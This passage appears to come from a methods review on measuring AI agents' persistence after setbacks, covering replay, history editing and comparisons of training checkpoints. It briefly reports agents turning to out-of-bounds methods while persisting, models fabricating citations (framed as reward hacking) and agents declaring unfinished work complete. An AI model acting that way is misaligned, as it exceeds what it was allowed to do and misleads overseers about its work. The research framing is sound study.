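With five continuations per arm and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 32 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take 50 continuations per arm. The error is smaller when success is very rare or very common. In the email example, the difference between one and three successes out of five could easily be chance.

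Averaging over runs reduces the error much more. For 62 independent runs, the error falls to $0.316/\sqrt{62} = 0.040$, or about 4 points. This includes only random variation in the continuations. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, which implies a standard error of about 6. That error is larger because it also includes variation between failures. Some are much easier to repair than others, so a different set of 62 would have given a different average.

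Continuing the same runs more times would not remove that second source of error. Canale and Soulis found that using one continuation per arm instead of five changed a model's score by 3.2 points on average. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two leading models would take about 84 runs, and a 5-point difference about 337. With a limited budget, saving more states is therefore usually better than continuing each one many more times.

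### The same comparison with persistence as the outcome

None of these scores measures persistence, but the scoring rule can be adapted by replacing success with what the agent does after a setback. Researchers would save the state just after a failure, so that both arms contain the same setback. Replacing the failed action, as ReplayRCA does, could remove the setback itself. If $c$ is the original condition, $c'$ the changed one and $Z$ a measure of persistence, the effect is

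$$\hat{\rho}_Z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Z_j(c') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Z_j(c)$$

Here $Z$ could be the number of further attempts, or it could be 1 if the agent switches to a different method and 0 otherwise. The change from $c$ to $c'$ could be removing a reminder or editing the history.

Researchers should record repeating and switching separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose a download has failed, and researchers run 20 continuations with a reminder to keep working and 20 without it:

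| Agent's next response (invented figures) | Placebo, with the reminder | Reminder removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2 | 8 | +30 points |
| Repeats the same command | 12 | 3 | −45 points |
| Switches to another source | 6 | 9 | +15 points |

The agent continued in 90% of the placebo runs and 60% of the runs without the reminder, so removing the reminder reduced persistence. All of the reduction came from less repeating. Switching became more common, but its standard error is about 15 points, so that increase could be chance.

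Altered continuations are best compared with the placebo continuations, not with the original run, because researchers would probably choose an episode in which the agent was unusually persistent. Some of that persistence may have been luck, so continuations from the same state would tend to be less persistent even if nothing had changed.

The scaffold is also part of both arms. In ReplayRCA, if the worker replies without calling a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue. The worker can therefore stop only by declaring the task complete or running out of steps. A replay experiment in that scaffold could show how a changed history affects the worker's next actions, but it would hide most attempts to give up.

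### Hosted models and the cost of replay

Companies often run models on their own servers and don't let researchers control the hardware or software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such hosted model, and none of four repeated calls produced the same output, whereas all 34 calls did on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is very small, but such differences have a known cause. Differences in hardware, or in how many requests a server processes together, can change the rounding in a model's calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output may then diverge.

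Reruns can end differently even with the temperature set to zero. Luan and colleagues used that setting with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68.0% of the time. Supplying the recorded results up to a chosen step raised this to 80.8%. Some of the remaining variation may have come from tools that ran live after that step.

Researchers can still restore an episode that used a hosted model, because the record contains the model's earlier responses. They can't reproduce the continuation exactly, so they have to compare averages. They also need to run the placebo and the changed condition during the same period, because the company may update the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment. Alternating between the two conditions would spread any change in the model over both.

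The time needed to restore states depends on the method. ReplayRCA used 6,258 continuations, including development and trial runs. At the speeds that Dong and colleagues measured, restoring that many states would take about 25 hours by re-execution and 12 seconds with DeltaBox.

Faster restoration doesn't reduce the cost of the model calls that follow. The whole ReplayRCA project processed 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens, even though its workers were small models and took only about six steps per continuation. Canale and Soulis estimate that using a frontier model as the worker would take 10 to 100 times as much computation per intervention. Highly persistent agents would also cost more to run because their continuations last longer. Researchers can save money by capping the length of continuations, but they then need survival curves to account for the runs that reach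 the cap.

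## Continuing from one state with different histories

Researchers can restore an episode, change the agent's record of how it got there, and let it continue. For example, if an agent has failed five times to download a file, they can delete some of those failures from its context without changing its files or running processes. Any reliable difference in what the agent does next must then come from the change to the record.

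Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to alter a history:

- Repair it, by correcting its errors or substituting the history of an agent that made none.
- Attribute the same words to another source, such as the user, a tool or a different agent.
- Replace it with synthetic text of the same length, either neutral or idealized.
- Insert something new, such as an error, an outdated value or a summary.

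Researchers have tried all four. Of the main experiments, only the one on inserted summaries used an executable environment, where actions change files or accounts. None measured persistence after a setback, so applying their results to persistence is an inference.

### Repaired history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model sees a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

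Some of that decline would occur even if accuracy on each turn stayed constant. A model that gets each turn right 99% of the time will complete 100 turns without a mistake in only 37% of runs ($0.99^{100}$). But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the longer context made the task harder, or the errors already in it led to more errors. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

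Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, in the large models too. Asking models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of errors, but Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model less likely to continue a pattern, or that leaving earlier reasoning out of the context helps, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

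A wrong total in this task changes only the text. Still, the result suggests one way a history of failures could prolong an episode. If past errors make the next attempt more likely to fail, the agent will make more attempts even if its willingness to continue hasn't changed.

### The same words from another source

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about a mathematics or logic problem. They kept the problems where the model failed to correct it, then told the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the statement verbatim as a message from the user, a tool's response or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

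| Model (mathematics problems) | Told to check, no copy | Copy from the user | Copy in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. At least one outside source significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of the combinations, or 9 after adjustment for multiple tests.

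This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the original statement stayed in the model's reasoning and the copy could have drawn attention to it. A control with Qwen2.5-72B suggests that repetition explains little of the effect, since a copy inside the model's own reasoning raised corrections by only 6.7 points. Setting the copy apart with tags that named no source raised them by up to 23.3 points, and presenting it as system memory raised them by 53.3 points. So a little over half of the largest gain came from the attribution, and the rest from marking the statement off from the surrounding text.

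The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong statement, and the accuracy of their final answers changed little. In a separate test, however, the statement's source strongly affected whether a model relied on it. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, it adopted a wrong statement placed in its own reasoning about 83% of the time and one from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. An agent might likewise abandon a failed method sooner if its context attributes that method to someone else. But Chen and colleagues supplied even the statements in the model's "own" reasoning, so they didn't test mistakes that the models had made themselves.

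### Synthetic history of equal length

In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played repeated games for up to 500 rounds. The players do best as a group if they cooperate, but each can be tempted to defect. In one of the games, the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 9.5% when it could see the last 80.

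The longer record contained both more text and more defections. To separate their effects, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it rose from 6.9% to 97.4% in one model when only the two most recent rounds were real. The number of rounds stayed the same, so their content must have caused the increase.

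The invented rounds were idealized, so the models may have cooperated more either because the defections were gone or because they now had 78 examples of cooperation to imitate. Replacing the same rounds with unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations. The same problem would arise in a study of persistence that replaced an agent's failures with successes.

Reasoning often made the history matter more in these games. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in one game when it answered directly, but 6.9% when it had to reason first. In the running-total task, the models trained to reason ignored past errors. The two tasks differ in the kind of reasoning involved and in how relevant the history is. An old arithmetic mistake is irrelevant to the next addition, but a partner's defections are evidence about what the partner will do. A failed command is more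 like a defection because it is evidence about whether the next attempt will work.

### An inserted summary

Many scaffolds shorten a long history by having a model summarize it. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects an agent's next actions, using MiniMax-M3 in the simulated apps of AppWorld. They re-created the state at 590 points where the scaffold had written a summary, but did not check that the re-created state matched the original. They then let the agent take up to five actions, either with the new summary or with the context from just before the summary.

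Over 4,640 continuations, the summary made the first action 10.8 percentage points more likely to fail with an error. It also made the agent 3.1 points more likely to repeat an earlier call exactly, and this increase was larger at the second action. So a change in the text alone can make an agent repeat itself more. The agent may have repeated calls to look up information that the summary had left out, rather than to retry them.

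Another test by Min and colleagues measures more directly whether an agent continues. At the last decision before each run ended, they sampled ten responses with each of three versions of the history, without carrying them out. With the tightest limit on context, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. The original runs had presumably ended at these points with the summary in context, which should, if anything, have raised the summary's percentage. The agent had probably finished its task and met no setback, so continuing more often with the summary was probably not a sign of determination.

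An average over many summaries can also mislead. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that most summaries do mild harm and a few do severe harm.

Researchers can insert false information in the same way. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replace a piece of evidence partway through a search and then let the agent continue. This shows whether the agent notices the error and recovers, which editing a finished transcript would not show.

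### Changing the record or changing the world

A mistake can affect an agent's later behavior through its history and through the world it acts in. Let $Y(h, w)$ be the average outcome when the agent continues with history $h$ in world $w$, which includes its files, accounts and running processes. Suppose a mistake led to the actual pair $(h, w)$, and that without it the pair would have been $(h', w')$. The total effect of removing the mistake then has two parts:

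$$Y(h', w') - Y(h, w) = \underbrace{Y(h', w) - Y(h, w)}_{\text{direct effect of the history}} + \underbrace{Y(h', w') - Y(h', w)}_{\text{effect of the world}}$$

Both parts contain $Y(h', w)$, which combines a repaired history with a damaged world. For example, an agent might accidentally delete a settings file, and its tests might then fail. If researchers remove the deletion from the history but don't restore the file, the agent has no reason to expect it to be missing. The agent may spend twenty actions searching for the file, and someone counting those actions would record an increase in persistence.

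The agent could not have reached that combination by itself. The comparison could still show how it would respond if someone else had deleted the file, but not what it would have done if nobody had. To learn that, researchers can start both continuations from a state before the deletion and prevent it in one, so that the history and the world change together. They could also start after the deletion, restore the file and edit the history, provided they find everything else the deletion affected.

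Editing only the history is safe when the event left no trace elsewhere. This may be true of a refused connection, but not of a half-finished download, because the agent could later find the partial file.

When the continuations start earlier, preventing the mistake may also prevent the setback, leaving the agent with nothing to persist through. Researchers can avoid this by causing the same setback in both continuations, such as a server failure unrelated to the deleted file.

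### Inheriting a damaged repository

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, provide a large experiment on the world's side of this division. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Seven models worked through each chain under three conditions:

- The project contained the correct fixes for all earlier bugs, and the agent had a fresh conversation.
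- The project contained the agent's own earlier fixes, good or bad, and the agent had a fresh conversation.
- The project contained the agent's own earlier fixes, and the agent also kept its earlier conversation.

The average success rates, over the seven models and three ways of managing the context, were as follows:

| State of the project | Fresh conversation | Earlier conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
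| Correct earlier fixes | 58.9% | Not tested |
| Agent's own earlier fixes | 36.5% | 36.9% |

The average agent scored 22.4 points lower when it inherited its own code, even though it had no record of writing that code. Adding the record changed the average by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.5 was an exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. The untested combination, the record without the code, is impossible because the conversation would describe fixes that weren't in the project.

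The penalty also appeared only after earlier fixes had accumulated, as we would expect. GPT-5.5 fixed about 61% of first bugs with either starting project. On the third bug, it succeeded 75.9% of the time starting from correct earlier fixes and 28.2% starting from its own.

Jin and colleagues attribute 48% of the later failures to accumulated errors, because the same model fixed the same bug when it started from the correct project. Chance probably accounts for part of that figure. If a model can fix a bug half the time from either starting point, half of its failures would count as accumulated errors, even though the starting point made no difference. The difference in success rates between the two starting points doesn't have this problem.

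"Damage" is also a slightly misleading word for what the agents inherited. When the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier fix had left out a needed change about nine times as often as it had made an unwanted one. Some correct fixes also included restructuring that the bug report hadn't requested, which made later bugs in those projects easier to fix.

The experiment measured success, not persistence. But if an agent keeps failing in a project it has already edited, the code may be the cause even when the transcript is full of discouraging failures, and editing the transcript would then make little difference.

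### Methods that change one step

Several methods search a failed run for the step that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool with five interventions. At a given step, it can sample the action again, force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history, or switch to another model for the rest of the run. It keeps the earlier actions fixed, runs the rest many times, and reports how the outcomes change. Switching models would be particularly useful for studying persistence, because two models could continue from the same failure and the same history.

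Resampling a step also reruns every later step. Suppose a run failed because of step 4, where the agent makes the wrong choice half the time, and step 1 was irrelevant. Resampling either step 1 or step 4 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Resampling step 5 has no effect, because the agent has already made the wrong choice. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, in this case step 4. That answer can depend on the number of runs, since a larger sample can reveal a tiny effect at a later step. A placebo continuation, which keeps the original step 1 and reruns the rest, avoids the problem. It also fails 50% of the time, so resampling step 1 has no effect by comparison.

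Shah checked the tool on two small simulated processes with known causes. In one, it found the decisive step. In the other, two steps jointly caused the failure. The correct share for each was 0.455, and the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45. This shows that the calculations work in simple cases, but the demonstrations with agents used mock tools, and the method does not cover real tools with lasting effects.

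*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step in a failed run by replacing it with three corrections proposed by a model. A step counts as responsible for the failure if any of its corrections leads to success. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The 201 repairs to programming tasks passed when the researchers ran the code, but for the 181 repairs to web-browsing tasks, a model only predicted the outcome. A manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks put the precision of those predictions at 90.9% and 86.2%.

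The model proposing corrections also saw the right answer but was told not to use it directly. On SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions, the full method repaired only 21.9% of failures, and withholding the answer lowered that rate by 21 points. Withholding it made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved the results in programming. The repairs are therefore most convincing for code and much less so for search. Luck also matters more because any success out of three counted as a repair, and new model calls in later steps could make a run succeed whatever the correction.

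In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the result of an intervention to revise their diagnosis of where a run went wrong. Their method picks a suspect step, adds a correction written for that error, replays the run and checks whether the outcome changes. They evaluated it on four benchmarks for locating errors. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the correction is a message inserted into the recorded conversation, and the controls include a placebo and a correction at the wrong step. These controls are useful because a helpful message might rescue the run wherever it appears. However, the controls were run at a temperature of 0.2 and the main replays at 0, so the content of the message wasn't the only difference between them.

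Some failures aren't caused by any single step. *Before the Fall* classified 5 of 25 natural failures as cases where the problem was already present at the start of the run.

### An invented example: after the sixth attempt

Suppose an agent's sixth attempt to download a data file has just failed, and it has used the same command every time. The server refused each connection, so the attempts left nothing behind. Researchers save the state and run 100 continuations with each of four histories, all of which end with the sixth failure:

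- The real history shows the five earlier failures as they happened.
- The repaired history leaves them out, so the sixth attempt looks like the first. Showing them as successes would contradict the missing file.
- The neutral history replaces them with routine file listings of the same length.
- The reattributed history contains the same five attempts, but in a log from another agent that worked on the task earlier.

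The researchers record how often the agent runs the same command again. Each row below is a possible set of results, with invented figures:

| Real | Repaired | Neutral | Another agent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The earlier attempts don't matter. The repetition comes from the model's weights, the instructions or the latest failure. |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | Seeing the failed attempts prompts repetition, whoever made them. |
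| 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The attempts prompt repetition only when they appear as the agent's own. |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% | The length of the context matters, not the failures in it. |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | The agent treats the earlier failures as evidence that the command won't work. |

With 100 continuations per history, the standard error of a difference between 60% and 20% is about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to produce these gaps.

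If repetition falls only when the attempts come from another agent, the researchers still need to control for format. Moving the commands into a log changes their format as well as their source, and Chen and colleagues found that format alone can have a sizable effect. The researchers could separate the two effects by testing an identical log labeled as the agent's own work.

The repeat rate also doesn't show whether the agent persisted, so the researchers have to count stopping and switching too. For example, if the agent stops in 10% of continuations with the real history and 50% with the neutral one, the record of failures is making it more likely to continue.

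## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained checkpoints

If an agent repeats a failed command equally often whatever its history shows, the habit may come from its weights. Researchers can test this by running checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training on the same tasks. If the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning gives up after a failed download, and the one from after it keeps trying in the same scaffold, something in that stage must have made the model more persistent.

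### Running every stage through the same tasks

Let $P(\theta_k, s)$ be the share of runs in which the checkpoint from stage $k$ persists after a setback in scaffold $s$. The effect of stage $k$ is

$$\Delta_k(s) = P(\theta_k, s) - P(\theta_{k-1}, s)$$

Comparing checkpoints is a model swap between two closely related models. Neighboring checkpoints usually differ only in the last stage of training, whereas Claude and GPT differ in architecture, data and every stage of training.

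Many developers publish only the finished model, or the finished model and its base model. The Allen Institute for AI has also released the intermediate checkpoints for two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which are trained further with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 2 has its own base models and goes through similar stages.

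Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used four stages of OLMo 2 7B, along with checkpoints saved during a reinforcement learning run of the newer Olmo 3. They studied how models keep track of which label belongs to which item, but the same checkpoints could also be used to study persistence. They dropped one model from another public family, Pythia, because of duplicate weights. Duplicates like this could make a training stage appear to have no effect, so it helps to check that two published checkpoints differ before drawing that conclusion.

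Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, provides a good template for a staged comparison. The study covered 12 checkpoints, four each from Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Before querying any model, Naboulsi fixed a set of 900 questions and registered the hypotheses and analysis. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

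- The question alone.
- A request for at least two citations.
- A statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- A request for an answer about as long as one with citations, without mentioning sources.

To study persistence, researchers could replace the unanswerable questions with tasks that can't be completed. In the prompt, they could leave out any mention of stopping, tell the agent to continue, permit it to stop, or ask for thorough work without mentioning stopping or continuing.

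Testing a model after each stage of training shows when a behavior appears, which can't be determined from the first and last checkpoints alone. Tülu 3 8B gave at least one citation in 21.3% of its answers as a base model, 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 79.8% after preference optimization and 80.3% after reinforcement learning. Almost all of the increase came before reinforcement learning.

The effect of training also depended on the prompt. Asking for citations raised the estimated probability of a fabricated one from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained checkpoints (those from any stage after the base model), but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The interaction between training and prompt is $39.5 - (-8.3) = 47.8$ percentage points. If instructions to keep going interact with training in a similar way, a study with a single prompt could greatly overstate or understate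 training's effect on persistence.

The low fabrication rates for base models need some caution because an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication, and OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of answers. Naboulsi attributes part of the low rate to models not following the instruction. Similarly, a base model that rarely writes a valid command would show few retries of failed commands, but that wouldn't mean it gives up quickly.

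The study's 43,200 answers come from only two sets of base models and two training recipes, which also limits its conclusions. Asking more questions would make the estimates for these checkpoints more precise, but it can't show whether a different recipe would have the same effect.

### Interrupt loops in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives the most detailed comparison across training stages of how an agent behaves after setbacks. The institute published checkpoints from every stage. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, went through the stages in an unusual order. Mid-training followed pretraining and continued next-token prediction on more selective data, including recorded agent episodes. The researchers then trained five copies with reinforcement learning on different kinds of work, merged the copies' weights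 into one model, and did supervised fine-tuning last.

The researchers ran the checkpoints on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 scaffold, which gives the agent a live terminal session. If a command hangs, the agent has to decide whether to wait, interrupt it or try something else. They defined an interrupt loop as five or more turns in a row that each include a command to interrupt, exit or kill a program.

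| Measure | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Turns inside loops that exactly repeat the previous turn's commands | 61.8% | 0.3% | Few loops remain |
| Share of repeated commands that are waits | Under 5% | About half | Nearly all |
| Responses rejected by the scaffold, per trial | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
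| Trials that solved the task | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the agent got into a loop. The two rates, 12.9% and 11.6%, differ by 1.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is at least 1.7 points if the earlier checkpoints ran about as many trials as the released model, which ran 712. But the loops themselves changed almost completely. The mid-trained model often sent the same batch of commands turn after turn, while the reinforcement-trained model kept interrupting with different commands.

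The model's written reasoning changed in the same way. After mid-training, 53% of the word pairs in a block of reasoning inside a loop had already appeared in the previous block, compared with 19% outside loops. In 57 trials the model repeated whole blocks word for word, in one case 76 times in a row. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning inside loops was no more repetitive than the reasoning outside them.

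Loops nearly disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model had begun to wait for stalled commands, and fine-tuning made waiting its usual response. The researchers attribute this to the training data. In the fine-tuning episodes recorded with Terminus 2, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. In the terminal episodes from the last part of mid-training, it waited in none of 446 such turns.

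### What a single persistence score would hide

After reinforcement learning, the agent still got stuck about as often but stopped repeating itself word for word. Someone who measured only the share of trials with a loop would therefore wrongly conclude that the training had no effect on persistence, while measuring only exact repetition would make the problem look solved.

It is also unclear whether the reinforcement-trained agent switched to a different action. It sent an interrupt, then `exit`, then `pkill`, which counts as two switches if commands are compared exactly. If commands are grouped by purpose, the agent did the same thing three times, because each command was another attempt to stop the running program rather than work around it.

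A measure of how often an agent repeats the exact same action would count it as stuck if it sent three blank inputs while a program compiled. But waiting is often the best response to a stalled terminal. So researchers need to record whether the agent continued, whether it repeated an action, and whether the repeated action was a wait.

The average number of turns would mislead in another way. It fell from 43.6 after mid-training to 24.9 in the released model, which could look like a loss of persistence. But the share of tasks solved nearly doubled, and successful runs are usually shorter. Suppose successful trials averaged 15 turns and failed ones 61 at both stages. Those invented figures give the right starting average:

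$$0.378 \times 15 + 0.622 \times 61 = 43.6, \qquad 0.702 \times 15 + 0.298 \times 61 = 28.7$$

The average would have fallen by 15 turns with no change in how long the agent worked before succeeding or failing. Reporting turns separately for solved and unsolved tasks would help, although the tasks the better model failed would still be harder, as a group, than those the weaker model failed.

These results also come from one large model. The researchers found that extensive training on long tasks made the family's 3.7B and 7B versions prone to repetitive loops. To reduce the looping, they added a short final stage of preference optimization using examples of the models' own looping output. The same kind of training may therefore affect repetition differently in models of different sizes.

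### Shorter runs after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could plausibly make agents work longer, since an agent that stops early often loses its reward. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes that persistence is crucial for complex tasks but can amplify misalignment, because its models rarely gave up and often turned to out-of-bounds methods as they kept working.

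On ordinary coding tasks, by contrast, one round of reinforcement learning shortened runs. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Afterward, the median number of agent steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new software features, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. These medians include both failed and successful runs.

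This is one of the cleanest stage comparisons with real agents. The starting model was already a finished coding model, so both versions could use the scaffold, and they differed only by an adapter, a small set of added weights. But because the starting model was already finished, the study can only show the effect of one further round of training, not how a coding agent differs from its pretrained base.

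More frequent success may explain part of the drop on DeepSWE, where the share of tasks solved rose from 26.5% to 43.4%. It explains less on Terminal-Bench 3, where the trained model solved only eight of its 66 scored tasks. Even if all eight successes were shorter than every failure, the overall median would still lie at about the 43rd percentile of the failed runs, so the failed runs probably became shorter too. However, the scaffold caused another eight runs to fail, which would also have lowered the median if they ended early and remained in the count.

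The reward was the fraction of requested checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the work broke a test that had passed before. It included no penalty for taking more steps. However, Mehta and colleagues left runs that hit a length limit out of the training update, so only runs that fit within the limit could become more likely.

The trained model took fewer steps than the original model, but it was more persistent in checking its work. On DeepSWE, the original model's median failed run passed 86% of the target tests, and in many of the failures that the researchers read, it had declared the work finished when a requirement was missing. The trained model tended to check every requirement and write its own tests. The researchers drew these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they don't show how it behaves when it fails.

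### One attempt or many

Some comparisons of training stages measure how often a model succeeds when it can start over many times. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. Each model made up to 128 independent attempts at each task.

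Their main measure is pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of a task's $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \bigg/ \binom{n}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all failures. With $K = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary success rate, $c/n$.

Post-trained models usually did better on a single attempt, but the base models often overtook them with more attempts. On WebShop, the simulated online store, the base version of Gemma 4 31B overtook the post-trained version at about three attempts. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once and the post-trained model 56.0%. The 4B base model had not overtaken its post-trained version by 128 attempts.

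The curves can cross because post-training moved many tasks toward the extremes. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Suppose a base model solves every task with probability 0.05 on each attempt, while the post-trained model always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the post-trained model solves 40% of tasks and the base model solves 5% on average. With ten attempts, the base model also solves about 40%, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, and further attempts improve only the base model's result.

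Oh and colleagues call the loss of this improvement the sharpening tax. They first measure how much a model gains from further attempts:

$$A(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \bigl[\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}k\bigr]$$

The tax is the base model's $A(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. A second version adjusts for each model's failure rate on a single attempt. At 128 attempts, this version was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

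### Why coverage is not persistence

The sharpening tax can easily be mistaken for a measure of persistence. If $H$ is the number of the first successful attempt, then Oh and colleagues prove that

$$A(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(H-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{H \le K\}\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the average number of failures before a success, counting zero for tasks that the model never solves within $K$ attempts. It doesn't measure how long an agent keeps trying, because the researchers started every attempt from scratch, and the model never saw an earlier failure or chose whether to continue.

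Two agents can differ in persistence and still have identical pass@K curves, because the curve depends only on whether each attempt succeeded. If both agents succeed on 10% of attempts at every task, their curves match for every $K$, even if one quits at its first error message and the other works through dozens of errors until it reaches the step limit. Persistence can raise or lower the success rate of an attempt, but the curve can't show how much of that rate is due to persistence.

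A model whose fresh attempts all end the same way may not repeat itself within a run, given that reinforcement learning nearly eliminated exact repetition inside K2-Horizon's loops. The studies measured different models and behaviors, so they don't conflict, but they suggest that variety across fresh attempts is a poor guide to variety after a failure. Testing this directly requires showing the model its failure, as Liufu and colleagues did when they compared second attempts before and after reinforcement learning.

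*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring persistence by varying limits on the number of independent samples, $k$, and the amount of interaction in each, $T$. If success rises with $T$ while $k$ stays fixed, the agent is making use of longer runs. But the paper still measures success, and an agent could use all the interaction it was allowed without solving more tasks.

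Its results also complicate the claim that reinforcement learning always reduces coverage. With 64 samples and $T = 5$, the reinforcement-trained model solved the most questions in one category, followed by the base model and then the supervised fine-tuned model. In another category, training did not change what the model could eventually solve. The training set had only 200 problems, and the study had not yet tested the ranking at other sampling temperatures.

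### Giving a base model a scaffold it can use

Base models have usually had little or no training on the formats that agent scaffolds expect, such as chat templates, which mark who wrote each part of a conversation and where each turn ends. A model that has never learned the end marker may keep generating text until it reaches the token limit, or even make up a tool result and continue from there. Someone reading the log could mistake either behavior for a refusal to stop.

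Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple system prompt and more forgiving rules for reading tool calls. This setup raised the share of function-calling tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15.2% to 49.1%, averaged over eight base models. It made little difference on ACEBench, where the models already did well. The post-trained models did worse with it, so the researchers ran them in each benchmark's standard scaffold.

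That choice is fair if the question is what each model can do at its best, but it mixes two effects. With $s_1$ for the standard scaffold and $s_2$ for the simpler one, the comparison is

$$P(\theta_{\text{post}}, s_1) - P(\theta_{\text{base}}, s_2) = \underbrace{P(\theta_{\text{post}}, s_1) - P(\theta_{\text{base}}, s_1)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{P(\theta_{\text{base}}, s_1) - P(\theta_{\text{base}}, s_2)}_{\text{scaffold}}$$

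If $P$ is the share of function-calling tasks solved within 32 attempts, the scaffold term alone is about −34 points. Researchers studying persistence also can't choose a "best" scaffold for each model, because more persistence isn't always better. They should run both checkpoints in both scaffolds and report all four results.

The scaffold can affect a comparison between checkpoints even when they all use the same one. Terminus 2 rejected an average of 1.49 K2-Horizon responses per trial before reinforcement learning and 3.26 after, probably because that stage had not trained the model on Terminus 2's format. Each rejection triggers another request for a response, so some of the agent's extra turns were required retries.

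Ravulapalli and Chadha faced a similar choice when measuring what a model represents internally, because they could either fit their measuring tool once and apply it to every checkpoint or refit it each time. The two methods gave different trends during post-training. Researchers studying persistence could check whether their conclusion depends on the choice of scaffold by reporting results from both a fixed scaffold and an adapted one.

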